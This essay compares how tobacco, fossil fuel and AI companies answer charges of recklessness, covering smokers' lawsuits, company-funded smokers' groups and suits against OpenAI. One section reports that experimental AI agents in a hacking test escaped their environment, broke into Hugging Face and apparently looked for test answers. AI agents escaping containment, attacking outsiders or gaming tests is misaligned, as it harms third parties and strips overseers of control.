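# How tobacco, fossil fuel and AI companies answer charges of recklessness

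## The charge of recklessness and the ways an industry can answer it

A charge of recklessness is the accusation that a company knowingly exposes others to serious harm without adequate justification. Tobacco companies have faced it since the middle of the twentieth century, fossil fuel companies for several decades, and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) for the last few years. A company can answer by denying the danger, as both of the older industries did for a long time, but denial gets harder to sustain as evidence accumulates. It can also argue, without disputing the danger, that its customers chose the risk or that the country can't do without the product. Such arguments are more respectable than denial, and some are partly true, which makes it harder to say what they accomplish.

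### Knowledge, consent and justification

A charge of recklessness claims that the company knew of the danger, that it exposed people who had not agreed to the risk, and that nothing justified doing so. All three claims have to be true, so an accused company needs to defeat only one and can concede the others. A company that didn't know of the danger may have been careless, but it wasn't reckless. A boxing promoter knows that boxers suffer brain damage, but the boxers agreed to the risk. An ambulance driver who runs a red light knowingly endangers people who agreed to nothing, but most of us think the patient's need for care justifies it.

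The charge against the tobacco companies is that they had good evidence by the 1950s that cigarettes cause lung cancer, but kept selling them and told smokers that the question was open. Consent makes this charge harder to press, since smokers choose to smoke. That objection doesn't apply to third-party harm, meaning harm to people who neither used the product nor agreed to its risk, such as a waiter breathing customers' smoke.

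The charge against the fossil fuel companies is that some of their own scientists were projecting dangerous warming by around 1980, and that the companies expanded production anyway and paid for campaigns to cast doubt on the science. Much of the harm falls on people who burned very little of the fuel, or who weren't born yet. The accusers can therefore easily argue that these people didn't consent to the risk, but it is harder to argue that the risk was unjustified, because fuel does so much obvious good.

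Critics accuse AI developers of building systems that the developers themselves describe as potentially catastrophic, and of testing and releasing them without adequate safeguards. No one outside the companies agreed to this. There is little dispute that the developers knew of the general danger, since they have often discussed it in public.

The usual answers dispute different parts of the charge. A company using denial disputes that it knew of a risk. A company using the choice argument, as tobacco companies did when smokers sued them, claims that users knew the risk and chose it, so they are responsible. This disputes the accusers' claim that users didn't consent. The choice argument is hard to reconcile with denial, because it requires users to have known about a risk that the company says doesn't exist.

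Companies can use the benefit argument to justify a product's risks, claiming that it does enough good, often for the poor or the sick, to outweigh them. The coal company Peabody argued this way when it promoted coal as a cure for energy poverty, the lack of access to affordable electricity or clean cooking fuel. Companies can also use the security argument as a justification, claiming that restricting their industry would leave the nation short of supplies or dependent on hostile states. The AI version is the race argument, that slowing American AI would let China take the lead.

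Only people who used a product can have consented to its risks, so the choice argument is of little use against charges of harm to third parties. A justification can cover harm to anyone, which is probably why fossil fuel and AI companies rely on benefit and security much more than on choice. Unlike a plain appeal to benefits, the race argument also implies that American restraint would do little for safety, because someone else would build the dangerous technology anyway.

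### California's suit against OpenAI

All three parts of the charge appear in California's suit against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The suit arose from a July 2026 test in which OpenAI was measuring how well experimental models could hack. The models ran as agents, meaning software that carries out tasks with little human direction. Some of the agents got out of their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to KQED, the models had instructions to hack but none to attack another company. The complaint puts the number of agents at about 700 and the length of the intrusion at roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents got into five customer datasets, and Hugging Face's own investigation indicated that they were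 looking for the answers to the test.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. Bonta considers the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them, Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

On knowledge, California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, that it deliberately leaves out or removes, during experiments, the protections it builds into its public models, and that it chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint is weaker where it alleges that OpenAI "ignored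 or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, because a company can miss a sign without knowing about it. OpenAI maintains that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face reported the attack, days later. The complaint addresses this by arguing that OpenAI already knew of the danger when it decided to run such tests at all. That argument is reasonable, but OpenAI can still reply that knowing models can misbehave is different from knowing that these ones would escape.

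The argument about consent is shorter because there is less to prove. Hugging Face had not agreed to anything, and neither had the governments, businesses and private users who, the California Attorney General says, should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

On justification, Bonta's lawyers allege that OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety. They grant in the complaint that AI has great potential for scientific breakthroughs, economic growth and defense against cyberattacks, but only if companies develop it safely. That condition answers in advance the defense that AI's benefits justify its risks, since OpenAI can't use the benefits to excuse a lack of safety if they depend on safety.

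These are all allegations so far, but other states have made similar ones. Bonta is a Democrat, while the attorneys general of Iowa and Florida are Republicans. Iowa's attorney general announced in August that 15 states were demanding transparency from OpenAI about the same break-in (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). In a separate suit over harm to ChatGPT's users, Florida's attorney general accuses OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of "reckless and willful conduct". The complaint blames the harms on an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race" (ABA Journal, *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). Florida seems to mean a race between companies for money, not the race with China. Still, Florida treats racing as the motive for recklessness, while the industry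 uses it as a justification.

### Excuses, exceptions and who accepts them

Sociologists had named most of these moves long before AI companies faced the charge. In *Accounts*, Scott and Lyman (1968) studied what people say when someone questions their conduct. They called such a statement an account and distinguished excuses from justifications. In an excuse, the speaker admits that the act was wrong but denies full responsibility for it, as when a soldier who has killed says he was obeying orders. In a justification, the speaker accepts responsibility but denies that the act was wrong, as when the soldier says the dead were enemies who deserved it.

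In this scheme, a company that says it didn't know of a danger is offering an excuse. The benefit and security arguments are justifications. The choice argument is a bit of both, since it shifts responsibility to the customer and also implies that there's nothing wrong with selling a known risk to a willing adult.

Scott and Lyman took much of their list of justifications from Sykes and Matza, who wanted to explain in *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957) why teenagers break laws they believe in. Many delinquents feel guilt, admire honest people and observe limits on whom they may rob, so they can't simply have rejected society's rules. Sykes and Matza argued that they claim exceptions instead. The rules already have some exceptions (killing is wrong, except for an enemy in combat), and delinquents stretch them. They deny responsibility, deny that anyone got hurt, or say that the victim deserved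 it. They also attack their accusers' motives or appeal to a higher loyalty, such as the duty never to squeal on a friend.

The denial of injury is broader than its name suggests. One of Sykes and Matza's examples is the gang fight, which the participants may see as a duel between willing parties and therefore none of the community's business. This is nearly the same as the choice argument. The appeal to higher loyalties is the closest to the security argument, but the delinquent sacrifices the demands of society to those of a small group, while a company that invokes national security claims to serve a large group that includes jurors, lawmakers and voters. I expect that makes the company's plea easier to accept.

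The benefit argument has no obvious place among the five techniques, but a later study, *Public accounts*, identified it in letters to newspapers from people defending sports teams' use of Native American symbols. The letters contained mostly justifications and few excuses, and "assertion of benefit" was one of the four main types.

OpenAI's reply to California fits the older categories better. A spokesperson told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Scott and Lyman describe the plea that others have done the same and gone unpunished as a form of condemning the condemners. Xinhua reported that OpenAI also said the July incident had not affected customer data. This is a denial of injury, presumably referring to OpenAI's own customers, since Hugging Face's were affected. The company also promised better isolation and monitoring.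 Its statements in these two reports mention neither China nor cures, arguments that may be more useful with lawmakers and voters than with a judge.

Applying a theory about teenagers to corporations requires caution. Sykes and Matza were writing about people's own consciences, and they admitted that the evidence was "scattered and fragmentary". A press statement may reveal nothing about what executives believe. But companies, like teenagers, can claim an exception to a rule without rejecting the rule. For example, a company that defends itself by citing national security doesn't have to persuade anyone that endangering people is fine.

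Whether people accept an account depends partly on who they are. Scott and Lyman point out that a drug user's justification may succeed among bohemians and fail in court. Acceptance also depends on how grave the event is. People may forgive someone who carelessly lets a pet turtle drown, but not someone who is equally careless with a baby. *An Attributional Approach to Accounts and Sanctions for Criminal Violence* supports this, finding that accounts reduce punishment less for serious offenses than for minor ones. Excuses also become less convincing with repetition, because a person who keeps having the same accident gets a reputation for it. This helps explain why California emphasizes OpenAI's admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, when it had publicly disclosed only 27 cases.

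Audiences also differ in what they want from a company. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes pragmatic legitimacy, which rests on the audience's self-interest, from moral legitimacy, which rests on approval of the conduct as right, and cognitive legitimacy, which rests on the organization being understandable or taken for granted. An oil company seeks pragmatic legitimacy when it talks about the price of gasoline and moral legitimacy when it talks about villages without electricity. If people can't picture life without oil, the company has cognitive legitimacy and may not need to argue. AI companies can't count on much cognitive legitimacy yet. Pragmatic legitimacy seems to me the most fragile of the three.

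 It should last only as long as the audience is getting something out of the arrangement.

### Frames, and how to tell whether one worked

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects its cause, who is to blame and what should be done. This definition follows Entman (1993). *Framing* describes the process as picking out some aspects of something and making them more noticeable. Its example is the cold war frame in American news, which presented a foreign civil war as a problem, communist rebels as its cause, and American support for the other side as the remedy. A counter-frame is a frame that an accused party offers in place of its accusers'. In the race argument, for example, the problem is a rival state rather than a careless company, and the remedy is to go faster.

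Frames can change choices without changing anyone's view of the facts. Entman describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. When people were told that the safer program would save 200, 72 percent chose it, but only 22 percent did when told that 400 would die, which is the same outcome. In Entman's other example, which is closer to what companies do, most Americans in one survey supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and most supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

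These results probably overstate what a company can expect. Each group in the disease experiment saw only one wording, while jurors and legislators usually hear both the accusation and the answer. Entman also warns that finding a frame in a text doesn't show that it influenced anybody.

Blunting a charge means weakening its effect on an audience's beliefs or policy preferences, or on an actual decision. A company can weaken one of these effects without weakening the others. Suppose four of the five members of a town council believe that leaks from a chemical plant are making people ill, and three intend to vote to close it. Without mentioning illness, the company points out that the plant makes the chlorine for the region's drinking water and that the only other supplier is abroad. A month later, four members still believe the leaks are making people ill, but the company's argument has reduced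 the votes for closure to two, so the plant stays open.

If the price of chlorine also doubled that month and the company donated to two council members' campaigns, the argument may have had no effect. If a second domestic plant opens the following year and the council then votes four to one for closure, the argument worked for a year at most.

The same questions apply to a real case: who the audience was, whether its beliefs, policy preferences or decision changed, how long the effect lasted, and what else could explain the result, such as money, lobbying, party control or prices. The last question is usually the hardest. The best way to answer it is with experiments that randomly show an argument to some people and not to others, but these mostly measure survey answers given minutes later. Polls are weaker evidence, because the wording of a question is itself a frame. Companies care about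 verdicts and votes, but each happens only once, with many other influences present at the same time. The reasons decision-makers give don't settle the matter either. A legislator who votes to please a donor still has to explain the vote to the public, and national security is a more acceptable explanation than a campaign donation.

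## The smoker's free choice as a defence in American courts

Smokers and their families began suing American cigarette companies in 1954, and for about four decades they collected nothing. The companies' lawyers relied heavily on the argument that smokers knew the risk and chose to take it. Verdicts are useful evidence about this argument because they are real decisions and jurors often have to assign each side a percentage of the blame. But the argument has three legal forms, and a smoker who would win some money under one can get nothing under another.

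### Assumption of risk, common knowledge and comparative fault

The oldest form of this defence is assumption of risk, the rule that people who understand a danger and willingly accept it can't sue over the injury that follows. Daynard and Gottlieb explain in *Casting blame on the tobacco victim* that a tobacco company has to prove that the smoker understood the risk, chose voluntarily to face it and was willing to accept it. Both men worked to support the lawyers suing the companies, and they were writing in 1999, when those lawyers had just started to win. Courts generally wanted evidence that the smoker knew of the specific danger, so a vague sense that cigarettes were unhealthy shouldn't have been enough. Under the traditional rule, a company that proved this defence paid nothing, even if it had been negligent.

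The common knowledge defence depends on what the public knows, so it hardly matters whether a particular smoker had ever heard of lung cancer. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law many courts follow, published a comment defining an "unreasonably dangerous" product as one more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Good whiskey and good tobacco didn't qualify, because everyone knows that whiskey makes people drunk and that smoking may be harmful. States disagreed about how far to take this reasoning. Ohio courts threw out smokers' claims under a statute that mentioned common knowledge, while New Jersey's highest court left the question to juries in 1990 under an almost identical statute. California's legislature barred smokers from suing for ten years from 1987, and Texas passed a similar law in 1993.

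Under comparative fault, the jury divides the blame by percentage. If a smoker's damages come to $1 million and the jury puts 80 percent of the blame on the smoker, a company in a state with "pure" comparative fault pays the other 20 percent, or $200,000. In a state with a modified rule like New Jersey's, it pays nothing, because the smoker's share is more than half. A defense lawyer in New Jersey who raises the smoker's share from 40 to 50 percent saves the company $100,000, but raising it from 50 to 51 percent saves the remaining $500,000.

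By the late 1990s, 46 states had some form of comparative fault, and most treated assumption of risk as part of it. A smoker's knowledge of the danger then usually reduced the award instead of ending the case. Yet the companies often gave up the right to have jurors divide the blame. Daynard and Gottlieb suspect they were gambling that jurors who thought the smoker was partly at fault, but couldn't assign the smoker a share of the blame, would find for the company outright. The companies lost all four of the cases given as examples of this tactic, but Daynard and Gottlieb were discussing cases that smokers had won, so the examples don't show how often it worked.

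### Known to everyone, but not proven

The companies' denials made this defence harder to argue. In January 1954 the manufacturers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 330 daily newspapers, promising research to find and remove anything harmful in the smoke. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *The Boy Who Cried Vape* (2024) dates their acknowledgment that smoking causes lung cancer to 1999. Even then they conceded only that most researchers believed smoking could cause it, and they kept denying in court that smoking had killed the person whose family was suing.

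Tobacco lawyers argued that smokers knew the risks, but avoided admitting that smoking was dangerous by calling those risks "alleged" or "claimed". Murray Bring, a lawyer for Philip Morris, said in an interview for *The Second Wave of Tobacco Litigation* (Levin, 1987) that the basic question was whether people who chose to smoke "with full awareness of what the alleged risks are" should recover damages. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds's parent company, asked if he was conceding that smoking is dangerous, answered that he was conceding that people are aware of "the claimed risks". On this view, anyone who had heard that smoking was dangerous and kept smoking took a chance, even if the company still called the claim unproven.

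This position is logically consistent, since people can hear a warning that isn't true. But it fits badly with assumption of risk, because a smoker who heard both the Surgeon General and the manufacturer, and believed the manufacturer, hadn't understood the risk. Richard Daynard called it a "heads-I-win, tails-you-lose defense", in which the companies say that cigarettes aren't dangerous and that anyone who believes them deserves to die from smoking. Bring's second defense was that there is nothing improper about making a legal product that millions of people want. Oil companies say much the same about consumer demand for fuel.

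Executives took the same position under oath. Researchers coded 95 transcripts of testimony and depositions by 14 senior figures from six companies and the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm, and found that the executives repeatedly described smoking as an adult's informed decision and their companies as suppliers of information. Andrew Tisch, the chairman of Lorillard, had testified that he wasn't convinced smoking causes disease. When a lawyer asked why smokers should have known what he didn't believe, he replied that there was "a tremendous amount of information out there". James Morgan of Philip Morris wouldn't accept that the company wanted customers to "rely" on its statements, and said he wanted them to consider those statements along with everything else they had heard. Such testimony is good evidence of the companies' official line, but not of what the executives privately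 thought.

The warning label also helped the companies. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission ruled that packs and advertisements must state that smoking may cause death from cancer. The industry lobbied Congress, which replaced the rule with a label saying only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Michael Pertschuk, who worked on the bill as a young Senate aide, told Levin that the industry "basically wrote the statute". Its lawyers later cited the label as proof that every smoker knew the risk. They also argued that the federal law overrode state law on the same subject (preemption), so smokers could no longer sue over inadequate warnings.

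### Cipollone v. Liggett

Rose Cipollone of New Jersey started smoking in 1942. She chose Chesterfields, made by the Liggett Group, because the advertisements showed glamorous women and called the cigarettes mild, which she took to mean safe. In 1952, Chesterfield advertisements in magazines told readers to "play safe" and reported that a medical specialist had found no harm to the noses and throats of people who smoked the brand for six months. In 1955 she switched to L&M, another Liggett brand, whose filter was advertised as "just what the doctor ordered". Later she smoked brands made by Philip Morris and Lorillard. Her doctors found lung cancer in 1981. She kept smoking until surgeons removed a lung the next year, and then smoked occasionally in secret. She died in 1984.

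The Third Circuit's account of the evidence in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc* (1990) offers some support to both sides. Antonio Cipollone had been telling his wife to quit smoking since they married in 1947, and he showed her news reports about cancer as they came out. When she developed a bad cough, apparently before 1966, she prayed not to get cancer. But she had also read the industry's statements that nothing was proven, and she testified that tobacco companies "wouldn't do anything that was really going to kill you".

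Mrs. Cipollone sued the three tobacco companies in 1983, and her husband continued the case after her death. At the trial, which ran from February to June 1988, his lawyer, Marc Edell, told jurors that the defense amounted to telling smokers that if you were "stupid enough to believe us, then you deserve what you got", according to Christianson's *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*. The judge also let a psychiatrist testify that dependence on tobacco had reduced Mrs. Cipollone's ability to respond freely to information about the risks. Her family's lawyer recounts in *Important Rulings Emanating from the Cipollone Tobacco Trial* (Darnell and Nadler, 1989) that the companies had objected to this testimony as novel science about "voluntary behavior".

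The six jurors found that Liggett should have warned smokers before 1966 and that its failure to do so had contributed to Mrs. Cipollone's death. They assigned her 80 percent of the responsibility because she had known the danger and chosen to smoke. Under New Jersey's comparative fault rule, that reduced the award on this claim to zero. The jurors gave her husband $400,000 on a separate claim, to which the rule didn't apply, that Liggett's advertisements had amounted to a promise of safety and the company had broken it. It was the first time a jury had awarded a plaintiff money against a tobacco company.

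These two findings don't fit together well. To be mostly to blame, Mrs. Cipollone had to know that cigarettes were dangerous, but she could hardly have known that and also believed the advertisements. The Third Circuit noticed the problem and ordered a new trial on both claims in 1990. The judges ruled that Liggett should have had a chance to prove that she didn't believe its advertisements. They also thought the division of blame was unfair to her, because an earlier preemption ruling had kept jurors from considering anything the companies did after 1965, yet the trial judge had let them count her smoking after 1965 against her. The 80 percent figure is therefore a poor measure of what jurors would have thought of the choice argument if they could have weighed both sides' whole history.

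The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc* (1992) settled part of the preemption question, allowing smokers to sue over broken promises, fraud and conspiracy despite the label law. By then Antonio Cipollone had died too, and the couple's son had taken over the suit. The case would have gone back for another trial, but the family dropped it on November 5, 1992, after nine years, because their lawyers had concluded that they couldn't afford to continue.

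### What the companies' record can prove

The companies did not have to pay anything after Cipollone, so their record was intact. Levin counted nearly 300 suits between the 1950s and 1987, none of which the companies lost or settled. Christianson puts the number at 300 and notes that fewer than 10 went to trial. Douglas, Davis and Beasley, in *Epidemiology of the third wave of tobacco litigation in the United States*, identify a first wave of litigation from 1954 to 1973 and a second from 1983 to 1992. They found that Cipollone produced the only verdict for a plaintiff in either wave, and that neither wave led to any payment.

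Very few jurors heard the choice argument over forty years, so it would be wrong to conclude that jurors accepted it throughout that period. Of the roughly 150 cases that ended in the 1950s and 1960s, only 10 or 15 produced a verdict or a ruling. In most of the others the plaintiffs gave up, discouraged by rulings elsewhere or by the companies' legal resources. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds, paraphrasing General Patton, once told colleagues that the company had won not by spending all its money but by making the other side spend all of theirs. The choice argument and this strategy probably reinforced each other, because a lawyer who gets paid only after a victory will abandon a case sooner if jurors are likely to blame the client.

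Better evidence that the argument worked on jurors comes from the companies' own tests. *Big tobacco focuses on the facts to hide the truth*, by Risi and Proctor, describes mock trials that the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon ran in 1983 or 1984 to prepare for cases like Cipollone. The firm concluded that plaintiffs did better when jurors focused on the safety of cigarettes and corporate misconduct, and that the defense did better when they focused on the individual smoker's choices and history. "The well-prepared plaintiff tries us; we try the plaintiff," it wrote. Mock jurors rated Rose Cipollone and her family as by far the worst witnesses for their own side and by far the best for the companies. Mock verdicts have no real consequences, but the firm had no reason to exaggerate the argument's effect in a private memo, and the real jury assigned Cipollone 80 percent of the responsibility,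 which fits the firm's prediction.

### "Freedom of choice" in the news and in court

The companies were using the argument in public before most of the second-wave suits were filed. Pamela Mejia and colleagues analyzed news coverage of the industry from 1966 to 1991. According to Corporations and Health Watch's *Origins of Personal Responsibility Rhetoric in News Coverage of the Tobacco Industry* (2014), personal responsibility had become the industry's dominant public argument by the mid-1980s, though its use predated the Reagan administration, with which people usually associate such language. Mejia's research group, BMSG, dates the first of these messages to 1977 in *Food industry messaging pulled from Big Tobacco playbook*. Before that, the companies had mostly tried to create doubt about the science. This order is consistent with responsibility replacing a denial that fewer people believed,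 though news coverage alone can't establish the companies' reasons.

Tobacco companies preferred the phrase "freedom of choice", and they used it to mean two different things. Friedman, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *Tobacco industry use of personal responsibility rhetoric in public relations and litigation*, found that in publicity it meant liberty and the right to smoke, a theme that smokers' rights groups used against indoor smoking bans. In litigation it meant that people who chose to smoke were solely to blame for their injuries. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, since people have a right to eat in restaurants but can still sue one that poisons them.

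By the 2000s defense lawyers were making the free-choice argument but rarely using the phrase. Risi and Proctor used a computer to compare 318 closing arguments from 159 Florida trials held between 2008 and 2016, a little over 10 million words for each side. They looked for terms that one side used much more than the other. "Free choice" appeared 450 times in the plaintiffs' closings and only 32 times in the defense's. Plaintiffs' lawyers liked to quote an admission in a 1980 Tobacco Institute document that the industry couldn't defend continued smoking as free choice if the smoker was addicted.

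Defense lawyers talked about what the smoker, "he" or "she", knew, decided and enjoyed. They called husbands, sisters and children to testify that they had begged the smoker to quit, which proves more vividly than a historian can that the smoker knew the risks. Plaintiffs' lawyers used the word "customer" almost 20 times as often as defense lawyers, who avoided it because it implies a seller. Plaintiffs' lawyers also said "they", meaning the companies. In a randomly chosen pair of closing arguments, one from each side, there was a 96 percent chance that the plaintiff's would use "they" more often.

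Defense lawyers also admitted that cigarettes are addictive, which the industry used to deny, but they still denied that the smoker in question was ever addicted. They argued that a smoker who had quit clearly wasn't addicted, and that one who hadn't quit must not have wanted to.

Proctor has testified as an expert for plaintiffs, and some of the study's commentary is openly hostile to the companies, but the word counts don't depend on either. The study is also limited because plaintiffs in these Florida cases have to prove addiction, so both sides discuss it more than they would elsewhere. Risi and Proctor didn't compare the language with the verdicts, so we don't know if avoiding the phrase "free choice" helped win any cases.

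### Documents, addiction and plaintiffs that never smoked

In February 1994 the Food and Drug Administration and an ABC television program revealed that manufacturers were controlling the level of nicotine in cigarettes. Lawyers filed the first class action for smokers in March, and Mississippi became the first state to sue in May. These suits and others forced the companies to hand over millions of internal documents. In one from 1963, Addison Yeaman of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug".

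The companies' internal documents weakened the choice argument in two ways. If the companies knew things about nicotine that smokers didn't, then smokers hadn't fully understood the risk. If nicotine is addictive, then continuing to smoke was only partly voluntary. Most smokers had also started as teenagers. The industry correctly replied that tens of millions of Americans had quit. That shows quitting is possible, but people also quit heroin, so it doesn't show that everyone who failed to quit was free to do so.

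Smokers also understood their own risk less well than the common knowledge defense assumes. The choice argument is right that nearly everyone had heard smoking was bad for them, but many smokers evidently thought it was worse for other people. In a survey of more than 3,000 adults that Daynard and Gottlieb cite, only 40 percent of current smokers thought they had a higher than average risk of cancer, and only 29 percent thought so about heart attacks.

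Two trials in 1996 suggest how much the documents mattered. Grady Carter, who had lung cancer, admitted on the witness stand that he was responsible, since he had bought Lucky Strikes and smoked them from 1947 to 1972. The jurors struggled with this, but they had also seen evidence that Brown & Williamson hid what it knew about addiction, and they awarded him $750,000. In Rogers v. American Tobacco, jurors who hadn't seen such evidence decided that the smoker had assumed the risk, and found for the company. The cases differed in other ways, but the results are what the mock trials would have predicted. In 1999 a San Francisco jury awarded Patricia Henley $51.5 million against Philip Morris. Its foreman described the jurors as "angry" at the company.

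Even so, the companies won most of the time. Douglas and colleagues counted 75 cases that reached a verdict between 1995 and 2005, and plaintiffs won 31 of them, or 41 percent. By then only seven plaintiffs had received any money, about $115 million in total. Large punitive awards tended to shrink after the trial. HHS's *Tobacco Litigation Case Summaries*, an appendix to a Surgeon General's report, lists 13 of them. Five ended at zero, two survived in full, and courts cut the other six, one of which was still on appeal. Judges often reduced these awards on technical or constitutional grounds, which have little to do with whether the smoker was to blame.

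State governments sued to recover what they had spent treating sick smokers. The companies couldn't argue that a state had known the risk and chosen to smoke, but they could still argue that the smokers had. Most states eventually sued, according to Justia's *Tobacco Lawsuits Alleging Product Defects*.

In 1997 the tobacco companies agreed to a proposed national settlement that would have cost them about $368.5 billion over 25 years. According to GAO, the auditing office of Congress, the companies would in return have been protected from class actions and from punitive damages for past conduct. They had almost never lost a lawsuit, so the size of the offer suggests that they no longer trusted their usual defences. Congress didn't pass the legislation the settlement required. In November 1998, 46 states settled for about $206 billion over 25 years, and the four that had settled separately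 brought the total to about $246 billion. No jury had decided whether smokers' free choice was a defence to the states' claims. The 1998 agreement ended the states' suits but left individual smokers free to bring their own.

The legal scholar Ken Kersch dislikes the campaign against the tobacco industry, but describes the turning point in a similar way. In *Smoking, Progressive Liberalism, and the Law*, he writes that the industry held off its opponents with arguments about autonomy, knowledge and choice until they began to argue that smokers were ignorant and addicted. He considers this a disguise for paternalism. That is hard to accept as a full explanation, because the documents concern what the companies concealed, and people who object to paternalism usually object to fraud as well.

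### The Engle cases

Daynard and Gottlieb concluded in 1999 that the companies could no longer rely on blaming smokers. Florida's courts have tested that conclusion more than any other state's. A class action on behalf of sick Florida smokers, known as Engle after one of the plaintiffs, went to trial in 1998, and in 2000 the jury awarded the class $145 billion in punitive damages. In 2006 the Florida Supreme Court threw out the award and broke up the class. But it let smokers sue individually and rely on the first jury's findings that the companies had been negligent and that cigarettes were defective, addictive and a cause of 16 major diseases.

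Because of those findings, the companies could no longer dispute most of what they had previously denied. But the ruling also gave them the kind of trial they preferred, with one smoker, one family and one set of decisions to examine. Risi and Proctor put the number of possible claims at 800,000. As of 2019, only about 250 had come to trial, though the companies had settled some others. Jurors' views of the choice argument therefore made little difference to most of the original class.

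When juries did decide, they usually favored the smoker. Daynard estimates that plaintiffs win about two-thirds of the individual cases, according to the American Museum of Tort Law's *Taking on Big Tobacco*. He is on the plaintiffs' side, but his estimate isn't especially flattering to them, because they lose about a third of the cases despite starting with so much already established.

Jurors still assign smokers part of the blame. In *Schoeff v. R.J. Reynolds*, they put 25 percent of the fault on the smoker and 75 percent on the company. The Florida Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the smoker's share shouldn't reduce his family's compensation, because the jury had also found that the company did wrong intentionally. The choice argument no longer reduces compensation in such cases, but it can still win a trial outright if the company's lawyers persuade jurors that the smoker wasn't addicted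 or never relied on anything the company said. That may be why they spend so much time on the smoker's family.

### The Raine case

OpenAI has used a related defense. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed suicide at length with ChatGPT, took his own life. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that any harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse" of the product. It said that its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The terms of use serve the same purpose in this defense as the warning label did for cigarettes, and the chatbot's urging resembles that of relatives who begged a smoker to quit. But tobacco companies claim that the smoker knew the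 product was dangerous, while OpenAI claims that the user broke the rules for a product it presents as safe when used properly. OpenAI's argument avoids the contradiction in the tobacco companies' position, but it relies less on consent, the most persuasive part of the choice argument, and it is especially hard to argue that a distressed 16-year-old had consented.

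## Smokers' rights against indoor smoking bans

Outside the courtroom, tobacco companies used the choice argument to defend liberty, saying that adults should be free to smoke and the government shouldn't interfere. They adopted it surprisingly late. *Cigarettes become a dangerous product* (Dorfman, Cheyne and colleagues, 2014) examined news coverage, legislative testimony and internal industry documents from 1952 to 1965 and found almost no mention of personal responsibility. More than three-quarters of the industry documents denied that cigarettes were harmful (Berkeley Media Studies Group, *Framing health*, 2013). The companies objected to government action only in internal documents. In public, people argued about how the government should act on smoking, but hardly anyone disputed that it should.

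In the 1970s, according to BMSG, tobacco companies claimed that regulating smoking violated personal freedom. They were responding to a new kind of law. Arizona banned smoking in elevators, libraries and buses in 1973, and Minnesota required separate smoking areas in restaurants and workplaces in 1975. *Tobacco War* (Glantz and Balbach, 2000) describes Minnesota's law as the last of its kind to pass without vigorous opposition from the industry. Stanton Glantz took part in many of the campaigns the book covers, but it quotes the companies' own memos at length.

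### Company-funded smokers' groups

Smokers were slow to organize themselves, so the tobacco companies did much of it for them. In SourceWatch's *Tobacco Institute Public Smoking Program State Activities Division*, a speaker for the industry admits that smokers have few legal rights and have been "less than willing to stand up for themselves". When a Massachusetts transport authority restricted smoking, the industry secretly formed a group called Commuters for Fair Treatment to protest. R.J. Reynolds gave local groups a toll-free hotline, a newsletter and a guide to fighting ordinances, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Tobacco Industry's Smoke Screen*. The Tobacco Institute supplied a "Passport to Smokers' Rights" containing draft letters and preprinted postcards to officials. At the groups' founding meetings, nobody mentioned the health effects of smoking or the rights of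 nonsmokers.

The most ambitious group was the National Smokers Alliance. Philip Morris paid for it and the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller ran it, according to Stauber (1994) in *National Smokers Alliance*, a hostile but detailed account. The Alliance hired hundreds of young people, mostly unemployed college students, to sign up members in bars and bowling alleys. In Chicago, 180 recruiters enlisted more than 40,000 people in two months, and by mid-1994 the Alliance claimed over 300,000 members nationwide. A company draft from that year lists the Alliance's aims as opposing "discriminatory" taxes and hiring practices and promoting "accommodation" between smokers and nonsmokers as an alternative to bans.

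The Alliance later claimed 3 million members. In its 1996 fiscal year, it received more than $9 million, but only $74,000 of that came from dues, enough to cover about 7,400 members. Paid recruiters produced the membership figures, so they are poor evidence of how strongly smokers felt, although many smokers did resent the bans and a group can speak for people who don't pay dues. After Philip Morris withdrew its support, the Alliance's president had to ask Lorillard for money.

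Philip Morris made a more dignified appeal to liberty by sponsoring the 200th anniversary of the Bill of Rights, the first ten amendments to the U.S. Constitution. In 1989 it began a television campaign with the National Archives and offered people copies of the document. The Los Angeles Times' *Philip Morris-Bill of Rights Ad Opposed* quotes Guy Smith, a vice president of the company, as saying the campaign had "nothing to do with cigarettes". Smith reported 200,056 requests for copies. Sidney Wolfe of the consumer group Public Citizen complained to a senator that the campaign "smears the Bill of Rights with the blood" of the company's customers. The former congresswoman Barbara Jordan called the Bill of Rights "very human and very fragile" in a 1990 advertisement included in the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Big Tobacco in the Big Apple*. The next year the company sponsored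 a tour of a copy of the Bill of Rights, and physicians organized protests against the tour (American Medical News, 1991).

The Bill of Rights contains no right to smoke in a restaurant. Philip Morris could associate itself with freedom by sponsoring it, without making a claim that anyone could refute, and critics suspected that this was the purpose. People requested copies of the document, but the requests don't show whether anyone thought differently about smoking afterwards.

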